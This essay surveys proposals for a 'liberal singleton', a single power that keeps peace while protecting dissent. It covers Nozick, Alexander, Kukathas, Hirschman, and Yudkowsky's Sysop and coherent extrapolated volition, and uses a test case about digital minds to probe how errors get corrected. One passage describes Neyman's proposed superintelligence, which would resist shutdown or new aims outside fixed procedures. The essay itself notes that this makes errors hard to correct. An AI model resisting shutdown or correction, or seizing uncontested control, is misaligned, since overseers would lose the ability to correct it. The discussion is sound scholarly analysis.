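# Liberal singletons: proposals for a single power that keeps the peace and protects dissent

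## What a liberal singleton is and what correcting its errors would involve

A liberal singleton is a world order in which one agency at the top prevents war, arms races and conquest, and otherwise leaves people free to live, argue and experiment as they choose. Versions of the idea run from Robert Nozick's political philosophy of the 1970s to plans from 2025 and 2026 for keeping the peace after the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every domain. All respond to the same dilemma. Rival powers may race, fight or compete in ways that lead to outcomes none of them wants, but a single power strong enough to stop them could make its own mistakes permanent.

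*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for the research institute RAND, models the danger from rivalry. It treats the race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task as well as a person) as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Root finds that the two economies grow most under mutual cooperation, but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This result is for a game played once. States deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile, so the model is more useful for showing how the danger arises than for estimating how large it is.

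History has no case of the opposite danger to study because, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever*, no institution has ever held uncontested military and economic dominance over the world. They see no obvious path from AGI to such an institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Much of the AI debate, however, assumes that the first developer to reach AGI will keep its lead forever. Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) finds this assumption in classic writing on AI alignment, national security discussions and the valuations of AI companies.

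### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

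A democratic world republic would meet that description, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom's oddest candidate is a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people accept the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton.

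The standard for a singleton is still high. A government of the entire Earth would not meet it if independent space colonies were within reach. The United Nations falls far short because the permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against themselves.

### Few rules, great strength

A singleton is liberal when it enforces a short list of rules, chiefly peace and basic freedoms, and leaves other matters to those who live under it. Bostrom allowed from the start that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The enforcer is the person, institution or machine that applies the rules. The protected space is the set of freedoms that the enforcer guarantees: to speak, dissent, associate, experiment and leave. The enforcer keeps both of Bostrom's powers, so it could still redraw borders or set taxes, but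 it refrains from doing so.

A state can be minimal and still be strong. In *State-Building*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) plotted states on a graph by scope, meaning how much a state tries to do, and strength, meaning its ability to enforce its own rules. Sierra Leone attempted little and did it badly, while Turkey and Brazil attempted a great deal without the administration to carry it out. Fukuyama argues that the best state for economic growth does a few basic things well, such as providing security, property rights and the rule of law. Strength also varies between tasks within one state, and many governments can jail journalists effectively but are very bad at registering businesses.

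Fukuyama was writing about poor countries, but his distinction between scope and strength also applies to a liberal singleton, which has narrow scope and overwhelming strength. It cannot give up that strength, because an enforcer that some coalition could defeat would not be a singleton.

Eric Neyman's 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* shows what the combination might look like. It imagines the leading powers agreeing to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace between states. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack was bound to fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still handle ordinary murders. The ASI would stop or audit any attempt to train a rival of comparable power, and it would resist being shut down or given new aims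 except through procedures fixed in advance.

Even here the scope expands, because Neyman also wants the machine to block premature claims to space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and underhanded negotiating tactics. Neyman's example of such a tactic is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Forbidding extortion is reasonable, but the threatened act is a drawing, so an enforcer that polices such threats has begun to judge speech.

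A liberal singleton would need something to keep it to its short list of tasks. Stephen Holmes (1995), in *Passions and Constraint*, argues that limits can add to a government's power, because a constitution that stops officials from acting arbitrarily leaves the state better able to focus on particular problems and mobilise resources for them. Anthony de Jasay, in *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (Cato Unbound, 2008), does not object to limited government as an ideal but doubts that writing a constitution is a plausible way to achieve it. His doubt applies more strongly to a singleton than to a state. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and allies can win their cooperation by binding itself. A singleton that needs nobody's cooperation has much less to gain, so its restraint has to come from how its founders built it.

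### Value errors and lock-in

Suppose the founders are decent and careful people. They would probably still get something badly wrong. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments for thinking that our own society is guilty of serious wrongs it does not know about. One is inductive: most other societies, past and present, have been guilty of such wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably is too. The other depends on the sheer number of ways to go wrong. Each suspected mistake may look unlikely taken singly, while the chance that at least one of them is real is considerable. With twenty practices, each having an independent one-in-twenty chance of being a grave wrong, the chance of at least one grave wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. (The figures are only an illustration, and overlap between the questions would pull the total down.)

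Williams concludes that a society should treat the search for its own moral mistakes as urgent, and should keep resources and flexibility in reserve to change its policies quickly once it finds one. A value error is a serious mistake about what is good or right that a society has built into its aims or rules. Correctability is an arrangement's capacity to let people notice, debate, acknowledge and remove its value errors.

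Lock-in is the opposite condition, in which values or institutions have become practically impossible to change for a very long time. But "impossible" doesn't quite fit some of the central cases, in which, as the philosopher William MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), rulers could change course at any time but never will. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), avoid this problem by defining the term by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and has far fewer serious possibilities afterwards.

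They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess about society from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length, is unlikely to change its mind, and would still listen to a new argument. The distinction matters for correctability because the thoughtful society could still correct a grave error found late. A rash decision is more dangerous under a single world power because, as MacAskill notes, that power has no outside competitor to press it to change.

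### A test case: digital minds without standing

An invented case can test any liberal singleton. Its founding rules forbid war and guarantee every human the freedoms of the protected space. They give no standing to digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether copied from human brains or built from scratch as AIs), which are legally equipment. Decades later, philosophers and scientists produce an argument that many digital minds have experiences and interests as real as any human's, and that owning, copying and deleting them at will is a grave wrong. In this scenario, the argument is correct.

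Founders could exclude digital minds without malice. Goldstein and Salib want AIs to have a place in the political order, but they warn that copying AI voters is easy enough to break it. Someone who could copy a voter a million times could win an election. Founders also have no accepted solution to adopt. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists rights and institutions for digital beings among the governance structures still to be designed. A founding conference in a hurry might well settle for "humans only" and plan to revisit the question later.

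### Where the error can sit

The people who live under the enforcer might be the ones who are mistaken. For example, owners and most of their neighbours might think of digital workers as tools. This is the kind of error that a liberal singleton handles best, because people can work to correct it without the enforcer doing anything. They can publish arguments against it, and one community can free its digital minds while others watch how that turns out.

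The error might also lie in the rules. If the founding charter grants rights only to humans, it would still have to be amended even after everyone on the planet was persuaded that this was a mistake. In Neyman's scheme, an amendment would need a consensus of the world's major powers, so a single power whose economy ran on digital labour could block it.

The enforcer could also misread sound rules. Neyman's machine must prevent genocide, but whether deleting a million digital minds counts as genocide depends on who settles the meaning of the word. Neyman's suggestions include a panel of humans or AIs, a simulated panel, and whatever would be a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength, though Neyman says this last formula needs better specification. That kind of bargain would give no weight to beings without power, so it would repeat the founders' mistake every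 time the question came up.

MacAskill describes another method, in which an AGI enforces a constitution and its keepers reload the system's original version to check that later versions have not drifted. This is compared to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. The method would preserve the founders' meaning very accurately, along with any oversights.

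A single new ruling can correct a misreading of a rule, but not a bad rule. When beliefs in a society change, the interpreters may issue such a ruling if they are people who live there and follow its arguments. If the interpreter is a machine that relies only on its founders' intentions, those changed beliefs would not affect its rulings.

### Noticing, saying, persuading, changing

To correct an error, someone must notice it, be able to point it out, and persuade those who decide, who must then change the rule or its interpretation. Free speech guarantees only the ability to point out the error. It makes noticing and persuading easier, but a society can protect every critic and still never act on their criticism.

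The people who suffer a wrong are usually the first to notice it. But digital minds may not object to how they are treated, because their makers can choose what the minds want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be designed, and suggests that the population of a future dictatorship might therefore sincerely endorse it. A digital worker built to enjoy its work would not complain, even if its treatment was wrong. Discovering the wrong would then depend on outsiders with the time and motive to look. Williams wants societies to treat this research as urgent.

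The right to dissent protects human advocates for digital minds but not the minds themselves. The founding rules give digital minds no standing, and therefore no right to free speech, so an owner could legally delete one for protesting.

Good arguments most often fail at the stage of persuading people. Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, examined the American movement to abolish slavery and found that philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective. She attributes this to the way social power and hierarchy bias the moral principles people hold. One country's history cannot settle how much argument achieves in general, but this case is uncomfortably close to the test, since both involve a profitable practice whose victims' testimony the law discounts. If the powerful listen only once the victims have some power, minds without standing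 are in an even worse position.

Elections are less useful for correcting errors that don't hurt voters. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly because voters can correct mistakes without a theory of good policy. They only have to see that things are going badly and vote the government out. But cheap digital labour would make voters richer, so even if using it were a mistake, things would seem to them to be going well.

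The last step, changing the rule, needs a procedure that someone can start. Goldstein and Salib draw on an account of democracy as a "meta-institution", a set of institutions, such as legislatures and constitutional amendment, that exist to change other institutions. A liberal singleton may have these at every level except the top. The barriers that keep a would-be tyrant from rewriting the enforcer's aims also obstruct reformers with a sound case, and an enforcer under orders to resist unauthorised change has no reason to treat the two differently. Even when a procedure is available, reform can be slow. If most of the economy has come to depend on unpaid digital labour by the time a majority is convinced of the need for reform, that majority may still vote to postpone it. Williams therefore asks societies to set resources aside before they know what the mistake is.

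## Nozick's framework for utopia and Alexander's Archipelago

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is best known for its defence of a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing more. Part III argues for the same state in a different way, by asking what the best possible world could be if people disagree about what is best. Nozick's answer is many voluntary communities under a central authority that stops them from conquering one another. He had a single country in mind, but a worldwide authority of that kind would be a liberal singleton.

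### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment. Suppose Anna can create any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it. Every rational creature in that world has the same power, so each can stay with Anna or imagine another world and move there. The inhabitants of those worlds can do the same. Nozick calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an association, and one that some of them may not leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable when none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they think would last.

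Anna cannot make herself a tyrant in a stable association. If she imagines a kingdom where nine farmers each grow ten sacks of grain and give her four, the farmers can imagine the same fields without a queen, and they will go there. More generally, an association is stable only if no smaller group within it could make all its own members better off by leaving. Nozick relates this condition to the core in game theory, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its own members by breaking away.

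Similar reasoning sets the terms on which people join. If U is the value that the existing members place on a situation, after counting whatever they give up to Anna, they will admit her only if

U(with Anna) ≥ U(without Anna).

A person therefore cannot take more out of an association than she brings in, but she can get nearly that much. If Anna is a doctor whose presence is worth 100 to a village, and the village offers her 60, another village with the same need can offer 70. She can imagine any number of such villages, so the bidding continues until the offer approaches 100. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes, unless everyone there prefers another rule, such as equal shares.

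Nozick does not prove that stable associations exist. For example, if the total benefit of living together grew with the square of the population and were shared equally, each person's share would rise with every newcomer, and people would keep leaving smaller communities for larger ones.

A stable association can still be bad. Nozick grants that the principle its members unanimously accept might be "quite atrocious". Anna could also cheat by imagining people whose strongest wish is to be slaves in her world. They would never leave, so her world would count as stable. To prevent this, Nozick forbids her to imagine people in such a way that their wish to stay or obey follows logically from their description, or follows causally as far as she knows.

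### From the model to a minimal state

In the real world, people cannot conjure up ideal neighbours, communities get into disputes, moving between them costs money, and some try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick thinks the closest we can get to utopia is a "framework", a society in which people may found communities, join any that will admit them, and leave.

Communities within the framework can be far stricter than the state. A commune may require every member to share equally, and a religious settlement may restrict which books circulate, although Nozick thinks a national government has no right to do either. He draws this distinction because people in a small community cannot avoid daily contact with whatever offends them, and may own its land jointly, whereas citizens of a nation don't have to meet most of those who live differently.

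The central authority's main job is to stop communities from invading one another or seizing each other's people and property. It also judges conflicts that they cannot settle peacefully and enforces each person's right to leave. Enforcing that right becomes complicated when the person leaving has promised to work for the community in return for training it paid for, has a family to support, or faces punishment. Nozick raises these cases without settling them.

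He also sets aside the problem of controlling an authority powerful enough to do all this, and points to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. That is reasonable in a book about national government, but for a singleton it leaves out the hardest part, because checks and balances work by giving somebody else the power to resist.

Most details of the framework stay open to revision, and Nozick suggests that different regions could try slightly different versions and learn from each other. But he would permanently fix its voluntary character if he could, making it an entrenched rule that ordinary procedures cannot change. He defends this rigidity as very general, since it leaves room for almost any way of life. That is a good answer to someone who fears uniformity, but it doesn't help if the founders have made a mistake about whose consent counts.

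### Designing one society or filtering many

Nozick distinguishes two ways of looking for a good society. One, which he calls a design device, is to work out what the best society would be like and then build it. The other, a filter device, is to start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. Nozick thinks human beings are far too complicated for design to succeed. He asks readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and then asks whether the reasons we smile at them also apply to us.

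Filtering out bad societies requires less knowledge than designing an ideal one, because people who cannot describe the ideal may still recognise a bad society after living in it. In Nozick's framework, people try out communities, then leave or modify those they find defective. Visionaries can still design any community they like, but they have to attract volunteers. As the worse communities empty, founders copy and adapt the better ones, and residents who have seen improvements become harder to satisfy. People can also remember a rejected way of life and revive it when circumstances change, whereas biological evolution cannot easily bring back a discarded mutation.

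This is Nozick's account of how errors come to light. He thinks that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, the framework would be the best way to discover it and to convince people that they had found it. He says there are further arguments for this but does not give them.

Nozick says that a filter's results depend on which candidates go in and which qualities it rejects. His filter rejects communities that people dislike living in, provided those people can move. It should work well against a town that jails its critics or wastes its taxes, but it works badly when a practice harms people who cannot leave. In the test case from the previous section, a community that relies on unpaid digital workers could offer low taxes and a high standard of living. It might draw residents away from communities that had freed their digital workers, and migration would then spread the wrong.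 A defender can answer that some people will make sacrifices to live by their convictions, as many have in the past, but the filter doesn't help them persuade the rest.

### How the centre grows in Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an arrangement similar to Nozick's in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He wanted to resolve a dispute within liberalism over which harms a government may forbid. A government that may forbid only direct harms, such as violence and theft, can do nothing about tobacco advertising. But if it may also forbid indirect harms to society, every faction will claim that its opponents' way of life is harmful, and the struggle to control other people will resume.

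His solution is to let the factions separate. A wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists, strict libertarians and people who want to lose weight each found a community with its own charter. Above them is a united government, UniGov, which Alexander says does very little. Its duties nevertheless accumulate:

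- **Stopping attacks.** Every community contributes to an army whose original purpose is to defeat invaders. UniGov has to be stronger than any community that might defy it.
- **Handling harms that cross borders.** If one island's carbon emissions threaten another, UniGov can order it to stop, and send the army if it refuses. Somebody at the centre must therefore measure such harms and decide how much is too much.
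- **Blocking unwanted influence.** Each community chooses how much information it receives from outside. UniGov enforces that choice, so it has to police broadcasts and even imports of televisions.
- **Protecting people who leave.** Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket out. UniGov will destroy a city that uses any coercion to keep them, which means that its officials must be able to tell a threat from a family's pleading.
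- **Informing children.** UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child a class about the other communities, the world in general and how to get out.
- **Taxing some of those who move.** People might use one community's expensive schools and then leave to avoid paying for them. Alexander imagines UniGov charging them extra tax, which would require records of where they had lived and what they had received.

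Each addition has a sensible purpose, and most fill a gap left by the one before. Together they require an army, an environmental regulator, a censor of cross-border media, a school service and a tax office.

Of these duties, blocking unwanted influence makes mistakes hardest to correct. An island with unfree digital workers could lawfully shut out every foreign argument for freeing them, and UniGov's army would enforce the ban. The only exception would be the children's class, whose syllabus UniGov writes.

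In another version of the text, Alexander recalls running Archipelago as an online world-building game with about two dozen participants, in which he held absolute power. The game declined after about a year, when a couple of the major players left at the same time and he tried to shape the story more than some of the others liked. Its decline proves little about government, but both problems have serious counterparts in the debate over exit.

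### Kukathas's case for leaving communities alone

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would remove most of these duties. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. People may form and leave communities, and outsiders may not require those communities to be liberal. Many liberals want minorities to respect individual autonomy, the freedom to question and choose one's own way of life. Kukathas puts toleration first, both to keep the peace and because he considers forcing people to act against their conscience a serious harm.

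In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2003) recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his district and is poorly placed to judge his beliefs, but he has friends, family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in not having his worldview challenged. If so, UniGov's compulsory class would do harm as well as good.

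His argument about power is more important for a singleton. Kukathas (2009), in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, imagines two societies that both forbid aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, communities may not attack one another, but outsiders may not intervene in what a community does to its own members. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' freedom unless they have agreed to give it up. The Union needs a central court with the final word on what liberty means and when force may enforce it, because an oppressive community that could judge its own compliance would declare itself free. Powerful communities will try to capture that court, and if they succeed, there is no higher authority to appeal to.

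Kukathas chooses the Federation while admitting that even slavery might be lawful within it. He argues that the Union offers no guarantee either, since the American Constitution combined the language of liberty with slavery. J. C. Lester objects that Kukathas has no theory of liberty and so can mistake the Federation for a libertarian society. Lester also rejects Kukathas's argument that the Union must have a monopoly legal system. Lester may be right about libertarianism, but a liberal singleton has a monopoly at the top by definition, so the danger of capture remains.

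Kukathas's own archipelago isn't a singleton, because no single authority governs it. A singleton that adopted his restraint would keep the peace between communities and ignore what went on inside them. It would be less likely than UniGov to impose a mistake on everybody, but it wouldn't help people harmed by a mistake within their own community.

### Exit and voice

All three writers rely on exit, leaving one community for another. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted it with voice, the attempt to change an organisation by complaining, arguing or voting. The two can work against each other. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, Hirschman wanted to know why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. He found that the customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to road transport. Managers could live with the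 lost revenue because the state subsidised the railways. He expected a similar result in state schools when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones.

The same could happen with a moral error. Suppose that 40 of a community's 100 voters want to free its digital workers, and the 15 who care most move to an island that has already done so. Reformers now make up 25 of the remaining 85 voters, so their share has fallen from 40 percent to 29 percent. The 15 who left have clearer consciences, but the workers they left behind are further from freedom. Leaders may not mind the departures. Washington Monthly cites Hirschman's observation that monopolists can be relieved to see their critics go. According to Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's book, easy exit also gives leaders an excuse for refusing reform, because they can say that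 anyone who dislikes the way things are run is free to leave.

Loyalty can keep people in a community long enough to speak up. Those who leave can keep campaigning from outside, unless their old community uses Archipelago's rule against unwanted influence to silence them. Exit can also strengthen voice. Alexander argues that oppressors who keep losing workers will eventually have to offer better terms, such as allowing a union. This is plausible where the victims themselves can leave and their labour is hard to replace. Digital workers cannot leave, and an owner can replace one by making a copy.

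Alexander also doubts that people would use exit rights much. Americans can already move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and families where they are.

### Children and costly exit

Children are a central problem for a theory that depends on consent. After one generation, most residents of even the most voluntary settlement are there because their parents were. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist. He notes that a strict community may not want them to hear about the sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he does not resolve the conflict. Kukathas accepts that his view leaves children at the mercy of their groups, even where those groups practise genital mutilation. He replies that communities disagree about when childhood ends and what is good for a child, so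 an authority that settled such questions would have power over every family.

Norton, who is sympathetic to Kukathas, thinks this goes too far. He wants everyone to receive an education and have some means of support outside their community, and he wants the state to step in when parents deny a child basic medical care. He says past failures of state intervention justify caution but not a refusal ever to intervene. That seems right for an ordinary state. Intervention by a singleton is riskier, because a mistaken rule about children would apply everywhere and there would be no foreign country to show that another rule worked better.

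Adults can be trapped as well. Kukathas describes Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village who has never rejected her life, and counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, respond with Meliha, who hates a similar life and stays only because she has never heard of any other. Even if she learned of other communities, they add, she might die on the journey or arrive without the skills to support herself. Kukathas argues that making it harder to leave need not be wrong, since an employer does this by raising a worker's pay. But Meliha's difficulties come from her community's decision to keep women dependent, so Baccarini and Perhat want a state that guarantees people the practical ability to leave.

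Property can also keep people from leaving. Two men expelled from a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds its goods in common, claimed a share of its assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in 1970. Nozick suggests that members could protect themselves with a contract that requires compensation if the community later changes its character. Founders could negotiate such a contract, but their children would not have signed it.

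People who leave a community also need somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude as separate rights, and if every community excludes newcomers, the right to exit is worth very little. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) shows how this could happen legally. In its example, a private association shuns one family and any white person who refuses to join in the shunning. The result is a stable, apartheid-like order in which everyone is exercising freedom of association. Alexander's remedy is a capital city that UniGov runs and that admits anyone. This would help, but it would also make the enforcer the landlord and local government for everyone the other communities reject.

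### Errors that every community shares

A filter can only select from communities that somebody has tried. If every island keeps digital workers, someone who objects to the practice has no better island to move to and no working example to cite.

Defenders of the framework can reply that abolitionists would need a majority to change anything under a single world legislature, but under Nozick's or Alexander's scheme they need only enough people to found one community. If that community's economy survives, others can examine it as evidence. This is a large advantage for a moral idea that most people find absurd at first. But it depends on having somewhere to build, and Alexander concedes that the real world has no empty archipelago.

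The number of communities also matters less than how independent they are. If ten communities each had an independent 50 percent chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that all ten would make it is about one in a thousand. If all ten took their view from one source with a 50 percent chance of being wrong, the chance would be 50 percent. UniGov's class for children is such a source. It protects children from the errors of their own island, but it could also teach the same error on every island. Kukathas's hands-off centre avoids that risk but doesn't give children that protection.

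### Minds that nobody counts as members

Nozick gives every "rational creature" the right to leave. In a footnote, he says he means any being with the properties that give humans their full rights, but he declines to specify those properties. A thought experiment can safely leave them unspecified, but the founders of a real framework would have to decide which beings qualify. In the test case, they decided that only humans do.

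If a digital worker reached a UniGov embassy and asked for a ticket, the official would have to return it to its owner, because the charter treats it as equipment. An island that sheltered the worker would be holding stolen property, and UniGov's army would enforce the owner's claim under the rule against seizing another community's assets. American law once similarly required free states to give up people who had escaped from slavery. Kukathas's Federation has no duty to send runaways back, and its members may appoint agents to defend them, but both protections are for persons, so a mind that the law regards as a tool would have neither.

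If an island chose to treat its digital minds as citizens, UniGov would protect them from raiders, but only in the same way it protects the island's other belongings.

Even if the charter recognised digital minds, their makers could design them to want to stay where they are, which Nozick had to forbid in his model. The first difference he listed between the model and reality was that we cannot create the people we would like to live with, but makers of digital minds could. A worker built to want to serve could attend the class, visit the embassy and sincerely decline the ticket. To prevent this, the enforcer would need rules about which desires a maker may build in, and inspectors wherever people make minds.

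People who dislike an island's rules can move to another, but UniGov's charter, including its definition of a person, applies on all of them. To change the charter, the communities would need a say in the central government, and neither Nozick nor Alexander describes a procedure for giving them one.

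## Machine enforcers with fixed rules: Yudkowsky's Sysop and Goertzel's AI Nanny

Alexander's UniGov needs soldiers, inspectors and teachers, and a powerful community could bribe them or take over their offices. A machine might do the same work without wanting anything for itself. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel have each described such an enforcer. Yudkowsky's Sysop would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. Goertzel's AI Nanny would guard humanity for two centuries and then hand over power. Under either, people would depend on the machine to recognise its own mistakes, because nobody else would be strong enough to correct it.

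### The Sysop Scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligence that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it the Sysop, a term for a computer system's administrator, and described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

Yudkowsky's argument starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software. They live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky thinks Egan doesn't explain why, and he expects that independent polises would fail in one of two ways.

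If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressor is enough. Suppose that every new superintelligence founds its own polis, and that each has a 1 percent chance of being a conqueror. The chance that at least one conqueror has appeared is about 63 percent after a hundred foundings and over 99 percent after five hundred. (These figures are only an illustration. Yudkowsky compares the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.)

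If defence is easier than attack, a cruel polis is as safe as a kind one. Its rulers could create and torture trillions of minds, and no outsider could stop them. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis". Kukathas's Federation would have to tolerate one, because it forbids outsiders to intervene inside a community.

The Sysop would prevent both outcomes by running underneath every community. People could ask it for almost anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence. It would refuse to kill someone for them, give them more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or upload somebody (move their mind into a computer) against that person's will. Communities could build their own virtual operating systems, or "skins", on top of it, although Yudkowsky doubts that the real future would look so familiar. Other people could keep their bodies and stay on Earth, where the Sysop would also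 be present in case somebody tried to open a hell polis or create an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

The Sysop could be invisible most of the time. A person who disliked interference could do anything with the matter she controlled, but if she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, she would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful enforcer need not be intrusive. Bostrom has also imagined an enforcer that hardly anyone would notice.

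### Whose will prevails

Each person alive at the start would be entitled to an equal share of the Solar System, one six-billionth at the population of 2001, and the Sysop would keep track of ownership afterwards. Digital people could copy themselves very quickly, so dividing everything again after each new arrival might leave the whole population destitute within seconds. Yudkowsky therefore suggests requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum of matter, energy and computing power. If Anna's share could support a thousand minds at that minimum, she could create 999 and keep the minimum for herself.

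Conflicts between what people want then become questions about who controls what. Anna decides what happens to her own mind and property, Ben decides what happens to his, and the Sysop refuses any request to interfere with another person's mind or property without their consent. If Anna wants Ben's asteroid, she can have it only if Ben agrees.

A fixed rule doesn't help when people disagree about what it forbids. Anna might want to redesign her infant son's mind, or to make a new mind that enjoys obeying her. The Sysop would decide whether she was violating another being's will. As with UniGov's charter, anyone who thought the decision was wrong could not escape it by moving away.

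### Whether the Sysop could give up its power

The Sysop's rules are less fixed than they look, because Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build them in. He was designing "Friendly AI", AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He predicted that a Friendly superintelligence would choose to become a Sysop because of the dangers of conquest and hell polises. If it found that those dangers were not real, or that no single entity could safely hold so much power, it would leave room for many independent civilisations instead.

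This makes the arrangement easier to correct than an entrenched rule, because the machine could conclude that its supremacy was a mistake and end it. But no one else could make it reconsider. Yudkowsky thought the tendency to abuse power came from human evolution and need not appear in other kinds of mind. Even if he was right, a machine without ambition can still get its facts or its ethics wrong and enforce the mistake in good faith.

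### From fixed principles to extrapolated wishes

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, programmers' mistakes had become a central concern. Yudkowsky (2004) mocks designers who want to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles" and never ask what happens if they have chosen the wrong four. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. An AI that knew only a few human values might also sacrifice all the others to them, for example by restricting people's liberty to keep them safe. He suspected, as Williams later argued, that some practices that seem normal now are grave wrongs.

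His alternative relies on a distinction between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is therefore for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

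Each condition corrects a different kind of mistake. Knowing more corrects false beliefs such as Fred's, and thinking faster corrects plans that people would improve with another week of thought. Being more the people they wished they were removes motives they reject in themselves. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would not treat the murder as his volition. Growing up together means the AI also predicts how people would influence one another.

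"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is the degree to which the extrapolation is unpredictable.
- Muddle is the degree to which a person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation were too chaotic, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

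CEV is meant as a starting point. Its first task is to work out what humanity would want to put in its place, which could be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. Yudkowsky suggests that people might choose a small set of background rules that everyone could learn, which would be close to a liberal singleton, but he declines to program that in. Within two days of writing the essay, he had also made his own rules about weighing agreement optional, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt.

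Yudkowsky also rejects a simpler plan, similar to the Sysop, of extrapolating each person's wishes separately and letting everyone have their own way. A collective process could adopt that plan later, but starting with it would permanently fix the programmers' view of who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. For example, the wishes of a six-month-old, extrapolated alone, might not include growing into a human adult.

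### Moving the error into the method

The programmers no longer choose the rules, but they still choose whose minds to extrapolate, how far, in what order and how to combine the results. They could introduce a value error with any of these choices. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) observe that several methods of extrapolation might be equally valid, with no objective way to choose between them. One method might extrapolate each person alone and then add up the results, while another might let the simulated people argue first. If prejudice spreads through argument, the two methods could lead to different worlds.

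Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will make huge differences. He argues that the process can repair itself, because the extrapolated people may notice if its designers have weighted some wishes badly and replace the method. A list of principles has no such means of correction. As an extreme case, he asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He couldn't tell them to adopt his values, since they would tell him to adopt theirs. But each side might advise the other to rely on what people would want after learning more, and to include everybody.

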